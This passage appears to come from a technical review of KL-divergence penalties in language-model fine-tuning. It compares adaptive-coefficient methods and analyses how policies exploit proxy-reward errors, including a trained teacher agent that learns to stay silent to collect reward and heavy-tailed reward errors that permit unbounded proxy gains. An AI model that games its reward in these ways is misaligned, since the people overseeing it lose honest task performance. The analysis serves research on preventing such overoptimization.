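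With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it used nearly all 10 nats trying to establish the same pattern.

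GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3%.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, optimization can make a behavior certain only if the reference model already produces it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the reference model overestimates how often this simple, strange behavior occurs in real conversations, and optimization amplified the error.

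The experiment supports the claim that a policy can adopt simple, undesirable behavior while staying within a modest KL budget of an imitator. It did not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, so it provides no direct evidence that the same budget permits more on unfamiliar inputs. It also used a crude reward and only a few training runs, and silence was not a strategy for gaining control of the reward, which is the concern behind the theorem.

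### Why the budget covers the whole episode

Most of the KL divergence from staying silent came at the start. Once a transcript contained several empty replies, the base model gave further empty replies a higher probability, so staying silent added little more KL. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend counting KL over the whole episode instead of averaging it over tokens.

They checked this by retraining the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. The average divergence per token halved, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The average can be low even when an agent diverges sharply at the beginning to switch to bad behavior, then continues it for a long stretch with little further divergence.

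A per-token budget would also make the total limit depend on the length of the response. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token reply could use 2 nats and a 10,000-token reasoning trace could use 200. Developers who want equal limits on different prompts need to decide whether the limits should be equal per token or per response.

### Reference models that become too certain

Some reference models give narrower distributions on unfamiliar inputs, which reverses the argument. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies imitated expert demonstrations. Each policy was a neural network that gave a normal distribution over actions, and the distribution's standard deviation was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them.

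For a normal reference policy with standard deviation σ₀, moving the average action by a distance m adds roughly m²/(2σ₀²) nats of KL divergence, so halving σ₀ quadruples the divergence for the same movement. Rudner and colleagues studied a reference policy, represented by a neural network, whose σ₀ was smallest in unfamiliar states. The KL penalty was therefore strictest in states where the reference policy's actions were poor, and training became slow and unstable. When they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the agents performed much better.

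Rudner and colleagues' solution gives the agent more freedom in unfamiliar states, where Cohen and colleagues want it to have less. The two groups agree about how KL divergence behaves but differ about the reward. Rudner and colleagues treat the reward as correct, so freedom in unfamiliar states lets the agent improve on a bad reference. Cohen and colleagues assume that maximizing the reward is dangerous. Neither group measured which behavior a language model shows on unfamiliar prompts.

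### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A second reason one limit might permit different amounts of harm is that the reward can have extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence.

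The proof relies on a small increase in the probability of very high scores. If we raise the probability of scoring above a threshold t to 10/t, those scores contribute at least 10 to the mean reward, whatever t is. The next table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed reference distribution, where the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³, and a light-tailed one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
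|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and only rarely gives a response with an enormous score. If the enormous scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound. The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

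If errors were heavy-tailed on some inputs and light-tailed on others, a smaller KL budget would limit the exploitation of errors only on the light-tailed inputs. On the heavy-tailed inputs, any budget above zero would still allow unlimited proxy reward. Bounding the reward works better. For rewards within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in expected reward to R·√(KL/2), so a budget of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most a tenth of the range. But Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can introduce new errors. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a clipped profit has no incentive to limit very large losses.

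Another remedy is to replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. At its strictest setting, this limit caps the factor by which any response can become more likely, as quantilizers also do.

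### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Current evidence suggests that heavy tails are uncommon on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though one of the reward models gave an ambiguous result on sequences of random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences but found none useful to an optimizer. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, and they had to create heavy tails to study them, for instance by raising scores to the eighth power.

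Tails may nevertheless differ between kinds of input. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N with 32 responses per prompt on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. The highest-scoring responses were rarely worse than average, and every such case was in code generation. Because only one benchmark covered code, it is hard to know whether code in general or that dataset was responsible. A pool of 32 responses is also too small to reveal errors that appear only once in a thousand.

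When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the problems themselves, accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of 64 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. The fall was no longer statistically significant when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the unusual format probably mattered more than the missing information.

Light tails alone do not make a proxy safe, because errors can depend on true quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. If both are normally distributed, the best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one at about

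N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and incorrect (w) responses. For a difference in means of 1, the turning point is about 7 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A value of N that is safe for one prompt can be far too high for another, with no heavy tails involved.

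This dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. The dependence also makes the thickness of the tail an unreliable guide to the right limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that depend on true quality. Quality falls to its minimum in this case, and it falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter.

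*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts selection to each prompt's tail and reports better results than fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it estimates the tail of the scores, not of the errors. Scores in its setting have a maximum, and a "heavy" tail means that many responses score close to that maximum. The results support adapting selection to the prompt, but they are not evidence that Catastrophic Goodhart occurs on some prompts and not others.

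### A tighter limit or a different reference model

For unfamiliar inputs, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model rather than a smaller budget. Their model gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of how people act assigns to it. Suppose three such models with equal weight give an action probabilities of 20%, 1% and zero. A Bayesian imitator would average these to 7%, and making the action certain would use 2.7 nats of the KL budget. The cautious model gives the action zero probability, so no finite budget permits it.

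These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the set of plausible models includes the true description of the trusted people, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within b nats of the cautious model is then also within b nats of the people. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests become rarer over time.

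The proposal has no experimental support, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where catastrophe is possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that treats a very large negative reward as possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes less likely to try novel schemes.

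Any method that stays close to human behavior can also rule out unfamiliar actions whose results people would approve of. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argued that people can often judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar actions. They could recognize that an AI had cured malaria even if it took no steps they might take themselves. Departures from the reference are not always harmful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with a deliberately cautious reward model, training without a KL penalty gave better results than training with one.

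An input's novelty is a stronger reason to change the reference model than to tighten the limit. If the reference model gives a dangerous response 1% of the time on an unfamiliar prompt, even a KL budget of zero leaves it at 1%. A tighter limit prevents optimization from making this worse, but it also holds back improvements where the reference model is already unreliable. It also requires developers to recognize which prompts are unfamiliar. With a cautious reference model, a single budget would automatically permit less where the plausible models disagree. Until somebody can build one, developers could partly substitute for it by reducing the budget where several reference models disagree.

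## Controllers that adjust the KL penalty by run, batch and example

Training programs have adjusted the penalty coefficient β automatically since at least 2017. Early controllers use one β for every prompt and change it during training to keep the average KL divergence near a target. Later methods set β for each batch, each pair of responses or each single response. Most of these later methods were designed for DPO, where β has a second role that makes the results harder to interpret.

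### Keeping the average on target

The paper that introduced PPO, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), describes a simple controller. After each update, the program measures the average divergence between the previous policy and the new one. For the next update, β doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Updates occasionally still missed the target badly, but β soon adjusted. In the paper's experiments, the method did worse than clipping. Like TRPO's cap, it limits each step but not the total distance.

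Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to the total distance. They were training GPT-2 models to summarize articles and to continue text in a given style, and found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. That made the runs hard to compare, so for some experiments they fixed the divergence and let β vary:

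e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. This is slower than under the PPO rule, but fast enough for a run of 2 million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024.

Suppose half the prompts are at 1 nat and half are at 11. The average is 6, so the error is zero and β doesn't change. If the prompts at 11 nats then move to 17, the average becomes 9 and β rises by 2% on every prompt, including those still at 1 nat.

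This is acceptable when the reward is reliable, because the controller searches for the single β at which the average divergence equals the target, and a single β is then the best way to divide a given average among prompts. But if the prompts at 11 nats are there because the reward model is wrong about them, the controller cannot detect that from the average. Unlike a cap, the controller also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, so it pushes a policy that has already gained all it can at 4 nats toward 6.

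Variants of this controller remain in use. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.1. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp[α(KL − target)], where α sets the speed of adjustment, and keeps β between fixed bounds. Both use one β for all inputs.

### The two effects of β in DPO

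For each labeled pair of responses in DPO, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response (w) over the rejected one (l):

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In *SP^2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) differentiate this loss and find that the push to increase h has size β·σ(−βh). A larger β strengthens the push through the factor outside σ, but the β inside σ also makes the push fade sooner as h grows and the two responses separate.

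| h (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 6.9 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |

At the start of training, the gradient on h is three times as large with β = 0.3 as with β = 0.1. When h reaches 20 nats, it is about 16 times smaller. If the data contained many labels for this pair and 90% of them favored the first response, h would settle at log(9)/β, which is 22 nats for β = 0.1 and 7.3 for β = 0.3. With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so how far the model moves depends heavily on how long it trains.

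These two effects explain why researchers describe β in opposite terms. A larger β produces stronger updates according to He and colleagues, but more conservative ones according to Rho (2025) in *Margin Adaptive DPO*. Each description is correct for part of the range of h.

The effect of β also depends on the optimizer. Most of this work uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes little. When one β applies to a whole run, its scaling of the gradients therefore largely cancels, and a larger β mostly means a tighter limit. But if β differs between pairs, the scaling changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, so a result about the best β for a whole dataset may not carry over to individual pairs.

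### Rules based on the gap between two responses

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) began *β-DPO* with such a result. They trained small Pythia models on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses, where the two responses are often of similar quality. They also made an easier version by replacing each rejected response with one from a Pythia model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β tended to help on the easier ones. They concluded that close pairs are informative and need a low β, while easy pairs need a high β to prevent overfitting.

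Their signal is the margin M = β₀·h, where β₀ is a baseline coefficient, usually 0.1. The obvious rule for pair i is

βᵢ = β₀ · [1 + α(Mᵢ − M₀)],

where M₀ is a running average of the margin and α sets the strength of the adjustment. They rejected this rule as unstable and replaced Mᵢ with the average margin of the batch, so that all pairs in the batch share one β. Their full method, β-DPO, also discards a fifth of each batch, favoring pairs whose margins are near the average.

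GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with batch-level β and 57.1% with batch-level β plus the filter. For the 410-million-parameter model, the rates were 26.2%, 27.2% and 30.2%, so most of the smaller model's gain came from the filter.

The case against setting β for each pair comes from an ablation on mixtures of the two datasets. These are the win rates at the lowest and highest shares of easy pairs:

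| Share of easy pairs | Fixed β | β for each pair | β for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which get extreme values of β and then move to even more extreme margins. They repeated the comparison with margins from two external reward models, using SimPO, a relative of DPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the stronger reward model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, was 53.7% with a fixed β, 49.1% with β set by pair and 54.9% with β set by batch. Setting β by pair can therefore hurt performance even when the margins don't come from the model being trained.

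Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless set β for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the current model would treat a pair if β were slightly different. No retraining is necessary. The exponential solution implies that a model trained at another β is approximately a weighted combination of the current model and the reference, so the program combines their logits, the scores from which each model computes the probabilities of the next token:

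- for β/(1+ε), a slightly looser limit: (1+ε) × current − ε × reference
- for β/(1−ε), a slightly tighter limit: (1−ε) × current + ε × reference

If the log odds of the preferred response increase steadily from the tighter limit to the looser one, the pair gets the looser limit. If they decrease steadily, it gets the tighter one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average of the β values in the batch becomes the baseline for the next step.

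The result usually depends on whether training has so far moved the model towards or away from the label on that pair. Lee and colleagues report that pairs given a higher β have smaller margins on average, the opposite of β-DPO's rule. They want this because a higher β strengthens the gradient on pairs that the model still confuses.

On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 from 40.3% to 46.4% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 26.8% to 35.6%. β-DPO reached 43.4% with Llama 3, according to the earlier paper. Gains from ε-DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, were smaller, at 4.1 points for Llama and 0.9 for Mistral.

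These gains may not come from differences in β between pairs. If ε were 0.01, for example, the values of β within a step could differ by only about 2%. The baseline β also changes between steps. With the same ε, it would fall by 63% for all pairs if every pair in 100 successive batches received the looser limit. Much of the method's effect could come from this moving baseline, which is a schedule for the whole run. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't separate the baseline's effect from that of the differences between pairs.

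SP²DPO, the method of He and colleagues, allows much larger differences. Before training, three language models rate each pair for the size of the gap in quality and for confidence that the label is right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair's coefficient is then fixed at

βᵢ = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

β is about 0.22 when the size is 0.8 and the confidence is 0.9. The ratings covered 59,960 pairs. The method improved the length-corrected win rate on two of four models compared with DPO using a single tuned β.

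### Rules based on uncertainty and on reward

DualLoop-DPO, which Chai (2026) describes in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines two controllers. The fast one sets β = β_base·(1 + 4H), where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty about it. The slow one multiplies β_base at each step by

exp[0.01 × (KL − target)/target],

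using a smoothed average of the divergence and making no change when this is within 10% of the target.

The two controllers rely on opposite effects of β. The fast one raises β to push harder on uncertain examples, and Chai says that a high β causes excessive drift from the reference model. The slow one raises β to reduce drift when it is too large. That only makes sense if most pairs have margins big enough for a higher β to reduce drift, which is doubtful in a run of 120 steps. The slow controller is also weaker. If the divergence stayed at twice its target, β_base would take the whole run to rise by a factor of 3.3, while the fast controller triples β at once when the entropy is 0.5.

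The study was small, with about 300 pairs, one 7-billion-parameter model and one random seed. Two language models judged answers to 200 prompts and preferred DualLoop-DPO to DPO with a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons. The confidence interval of 82.9% to 89.6% was calculated as if the judges' verdicts on the same answers were independent, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs. One judge preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO in 91.3% of comparisons and the other in only 63.8%, and each judge's rate against ε-DPO was almost the same as its rate against β-DPO.

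The comparisons with the untrained model are also hard to reconcile with the claim that DualLoop-DPO easily beats the best fixed β. In a preliminary test on 50 prompts, the best fixed β beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO's combined figure was no better, at 87%, and on prompts that test safety it won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model.

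*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADRPO, a reinforcement learning method that can therefore use the reward directly. It replaces the fixed penalty coefficient with β₀ − A, where A is a response's advantage over the average for its prompt. Above-average responses get a weaker penalty and below-average ones a stronger one. For language models, β₀ is 0.04 and A is clipped to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the coefficient ranges from 0 to 0.08.

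GRPO's advantages are usually much larger than 0.04, so in most cases responses above the average for their prompt have no penalty and those below it have twice the standard one. With a pass/fail reward, the average coefficient on a prompt is about 0.08 times the share of failures, or 0.072 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.008 at 90%. ADRPO thus applies a stronger penalty on hard prompts, although its designers present it as a rule about the quality of responses.

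The switch is risky when the proxy is wrong. In the three-response example at the beginning, ADRPO would remove the penalty from C, which had the highest proxy reward but the lowest true quality.

Fan and colleagues report that their method, ADRPO, reduces this kind of exploitation, and their best evidence comes from images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 to maximize a score for how well an image matches its prompt, using Wasserstein-2 distance in place of KL. On a separate predictor of aesthetic quality, the original model scored 5.53, an earlier method with a fixed coefficient scored 5.29, and ADRPO scored 6.27. The training did not optimize that predictor, so the higher score is a useful sign of less exploitation. But ADRPO also changed how the loss weights good and bad images, so the adaptive coefficient may not account for all of the gain.

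The language results are weaker evidence. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with ADRPO reached five times the reward that GRPO did, but the reward model that scored it was also the one used to train it. Removing the penalty on high-scoring responses would be expected to raise that score. In a test of reasoning about audio, ADRPO answered 76.0% of 1,000 questions correctly and GRPO 74.2%, a difference of 18 questions that could easily be due to chance.

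### Opposite adjustments for the same example

| Method | Sets β for each | Signal | Rule | β is higher when | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Batch | Average margin M | β₀·[1 + α(M − M₀)] | The margin is large | 43.4% against 40.4% for DPO (AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3) |
| ε-DPO | Pair | Change in log odds when β changes slightly | β/(1+ε), β or β/(1−ε) | The margin is small, on average | 46.4% against 40.3% for DPO (same test) |
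| SP²DPO | Pair | Ratings by language models | 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence | The gap is large and the label looks right | Better than tuned DPO on two of four models |
| DualLoop-DPO | Batch | Entropy H and average KL | β_base·(1 + 4H) | The model is uncertain, or KL is above target | Won 86.3% of comparisons with fixed β (200 prompts) |
| ADRPO | Response | Advantage A | β₀ − A, with A clipped | The response scores badly | 76.0% against 74.2% for GRPO (audio questions) |

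Suppose the model slightly misjudges every pair in a batch, with h = −2 nats, and that the baseline β is 0.1, α is 0.6 and the running average margin is 1. β-DPO then lowers β to 0.028. With ε = 0.01, ε-DPO would probably raise it to 0.101. If the entropy term is 0.9, DualLoop-DPO raises it to 0.46. Under the gradient formula, DualLoop-DPO pushes the model towards these labels more than 20 times as hard as β-DPO does.

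The margin alone does not show whether the model should fit a label more closely. A small or negative margin can mean that the model has not yet learned something true, in which case it should, but it can also mean that the label is wrong or that the two responses are equally good. Wu and colleagues treat close pairs as the most informative, but they also found that discarding the 20% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients markedly improved results. They suggested that those pairs, which have the smallest margins, are especially likely to be mislabeled.

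Chai acknowledges that DualLoop-DPO assumes uncertainty comes from ignorance and not from bad labels. To check this, the judges repeated 90 verdicts three times, and the share that changed was about 7% whether entropy was high or low. This gives the assumption some support, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. SP²DPO is the only one of these methods that separately estimates whether the label is right. It also raises β on pairs with a large gap, as β-DPO does, but for the opposite reason, to enforce the label more strongly.

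None of the five methods quite varies the limit by input, because β can differ between examples that share a prompt. In DPO, a response that appears in two preference pairs with the same prompt but different β can have two inconsistent implied rewards, and there may be no policy that satisfies both. ADRPO also gives different coefficients to different responses to the same prompt. These methods mostly adjust how much each training example influences the model.

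### Whether setting β for each example is unstable

Lee and colleagues suspect that β-DPO failed on individual pairs because it gives too little weight to confusing examples and relies on margins that do not always reflect the quality of the pair. A simpler possible explanation is that the linear formula can make β negative, as Rho points out. With α = 0.6, this happens to any pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the running average, and training then pushes the model towards the rejected response.

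Rho makes this criticism of the batch version, but it applies much more to single pairs. If margins were normally distributed around M₀ with a standard deviation of 2, about 20% of pairs would get a negative β. The average over 64 random pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so a batch would almost never get a negative β. The batch version worked even though it also gives slightly less weight to confusing examples, which suggests that extreme values of β did more harm than the direction of the rule. Averaging also makes the batch version's success harder to explain, because random batches from one dataset have similar average margins, so β should hardly vary between them.

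ε-DPO shows that training can be stable when β differs between pairs. It is a weak test of β-DPO's claim, though, because its adjustments are small and go in the other direction. SP²DPO is more informative. Its coefficients differ by up to a factor of ten, and it still did about as well as DPO with a tuned β or better. Rho's own method, MADPO, leaves β alone and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on a reward model's margin. The weights are bounded, and pairs with very negative margins receive the ordinary DPO loss. In a summarization task with a 7-billion-parameter model, its net win rate was about 5% better than β-DPO's at most sampling temperatures.

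So β-DPO's finding holds for its own linear rule, which failed with three different sources of margins, but it doesn't extend to all rules that set β for each example. A direct test would be to limit β-DPO's β for each pair to a range such as 0.03 to 0.3 and change nothing else.

### Better win rates and less overoptimization

A higher win rate from varying β could mean that the model exploits errors in the preference data less. It could also mean that the model has learned more from some labels and less from others, with no change in overoptimization.

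SimPO helps separate these explanations because it has no reference model, so its β only affects how strongly the model fits each label. When Wu and colleagues applied their method to SimPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for Llama 3 and from 28.5% to 30.5% for Mistral. The gains with DPO were 2.9 and 2.6 points. SimPO's gains were therefore more than half as large as DPO's, even though it has no KL limit to adjust.

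Testing for overoptimization requires plotting quality against KL divergence, with a measure of quality that was not used in training. Better adaptation should give higher quality at the same divergence, or a decline that starts at a higher divergence. Wu and colleagues report win rates, as does Chai, but neither paper gives the divergence at which the models reached them. Fan and colleagues plot their language models' proxy reward against entropy rather than KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, but for an artificial task in which the known reward function was a classifier's rating of how positive the text was. The reward rose with KL divergence, but they noted that the samples became less natural, which the reward did not measure.

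Lee and colleagues come closest. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted its win rate, as judged by a separate reward model, against KL divergence. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also had a higher win rate at a similar divergence than TR-DPO, which loosens the limit by updating the reference model during training. In another experiment, a larger ε made both the KL divergence and the win rate rise faster, so part of ε-DPO's advantage may come from moving further in the same number of steps. The judge was a learned proxy. The curves also average over all prompts, so they cannot show whether the pairs with a tighter limit were the ones that needed it.

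## Whether harder prompts should get more pressure or less

A prompt can be hard for the model to answer or hard for the grader to judge. The grader here is whatever produces the proxy reward, such as a reward model or an automatic checker. Most research on difficulty and optimization pressure considers only how hard a prompt is to answer, and measures this by the pass rate. But each kind of difficulty can occur without the other:

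| | Easy to grade | Hard to grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to answer** | An arithmetic problem with a numerical answer | A short persuasive essay, scored by a weak reward model |
| **Hard to answer** | A difficult theorem, with a formal proof that a program checks | An olympiad proof in ordinary prose, scored by a learned verifier |

A rule based only on how often the model succeeds would set the same limit for the arithmetic problem and the essay, although the essay's reward is much easier to exploit. It would also set the same limit for the two proofs.

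The pass rate is an imperfect measure of how hard a prompt is to answer, because it also depends on what the grader accepts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, grouped software-repair tasks by how often a model passed their tests. Tasks the model never passed were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required a typo in the output. A pass rate of zero can therefore mean that the grader rejects good answers. The quality labels came from an automated judge, which also made mistakes. Human annotators found that about a quarter of the tests approved by the judge's best configuration did not match their instructions.

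### The case for a looser limit on hard prompts

On hard prompts, the trained model has to move further from the reference model because correct answers start out rarer. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the reference model is a poor guide on prompts it mostly fails, so there is less reason to stay close to it. *CARE-RFT* (2026) applies a similar argument to single tokens. The KL penalty on a token grows without limit as its probability under the reference model approaches zero, yet new ways of reasoning may depend on such tokens. In the paper's experiments, training without a KL penalty improved mathematics more, but training with one preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

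This is a good argument against giving every prompt the same KL budget. It is weaker against a shared β, which already lets the model move further on hard prompts once optimization is strong. The values of β in these experiments are also small, with a baseline of 0.02 in Lin and colleagues' work. Making a one-in-a-million success certain takes 13.8 nats, which at that β incurs a penalty of 0.28 and raises expected reward by almost 1. The model would therefore learn the answer anyway in the exact solution.

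A small penalty can still slow learning in a run of limited length. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.04 in mathematics training delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. That experiment used the same β for every prompt, so it does not show that hard prompts in particular need a lower one.

A looser limit also cannot help until the model samples a correct answer, and on hard prompts a small group of attempts often contains none. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, describe the hardest prompts as limited by discovery. Attempts at the same prompt tend to fail in similar ways, so the chance of finding a correct answer is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Their method, which has no KL penalty, gives extra attempts and larger updates to prompts that are difficult but solvable, and avoids using much compute on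 the hardest.

### Asymmetric Policy Optimization

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, made β depend on difficulty prompt by prompt. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers, using GRPO and eight responses per prompt. Let d be the share of the eight that are wrong. For each correct response, their method multiplies β by

f(d) = 1 − exp[e·(d − 1)],

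where e is about 2.718. Incorrect responses keep the full β, and the method discards groups in which every response is correct. The multipliers work out as follows:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Multiplier on correct responses | Average multiplier over the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The limit is much looser on a rare correct answer than on a common one. But the average coefficient for a prompt hardly depends on difficulty, and prompts that the model never solves have the highest average coefficient. Like ADRPO, the method mainly changes which responses carry the penalty. That could still matter, because training moves the model towards the correct responses and the penalty on those responses pulls it back.

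The ablation compared accuracy on two benchmarks of mathematics with images:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO with a fixed β | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 64.1% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with β adapted to difficulty | 66.1% | 40.1% |

The adaptive β gained 5.6 points on MathVista over the fixed one, but dropping the penalty gained 3.6. The remaining 2 points are weak evidence that adapting the penalty is better than removing it. They amount to about 20 answers on MathVista's standard test set of 1,000 questions. Hong and colleagues also compared several shapes for f by their peak scores on MathVista. A straight line, f(d) = 1 − d, peaked at 63.5%, below training without a penalty, and a cubic peaked at 64.6%. The result therefore depends on the shape of the function, and choosing the best shape on the test benchmark probably inflates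 its score.

It is unclear whether the gain came from adapting β to difficulty or from relaxing a penalty that was too strong on correct answers. Comparisons with a smaller constant β, and with a reduced β on every correct response regardless of the prompt's difficulty, would help to tell. The effect of the fixed β was not quite uniform either, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation already weakens the penalty at very low and very high pass rates.

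Without any penalty, the MathVista score rose quickly and then declined, and the model did worse on general image benchmarks than with a fixed β. Hong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Their complete method, which also discourages long wrong answers, raised the original model's score on the general benchmark MMStar from 54.1% to 61.3%.

### EXPO's adjustment by batch

Lin and colleagues loosen the limit for a whole batch when the model does badly on it. Their rule is

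new β = β · (1 + tanh a)/2,

where a is the share of correct responses in the batch. The multiplier is 0.5 if every response is wrong and 0.88 if every response is right. Every batch therefore has a looser limit than the GRPO baseline, and the harder batches have the loosest. As with Hong and colleagues' experiment, there is no comparison with a constant β of about the same average size.

The rule sets the same limit for hard and easy prompts in the same batch. It may also do little to distinguish harder batches from easier ones. Each batch has 256 prompts with eight responses each, so chance differences in accuracy between random batches would typically change β by less than 2%. Most of the variation in β must come from the model's gradual improvement, so in practice the rule is a schedule that starts loose and tightens over the run.

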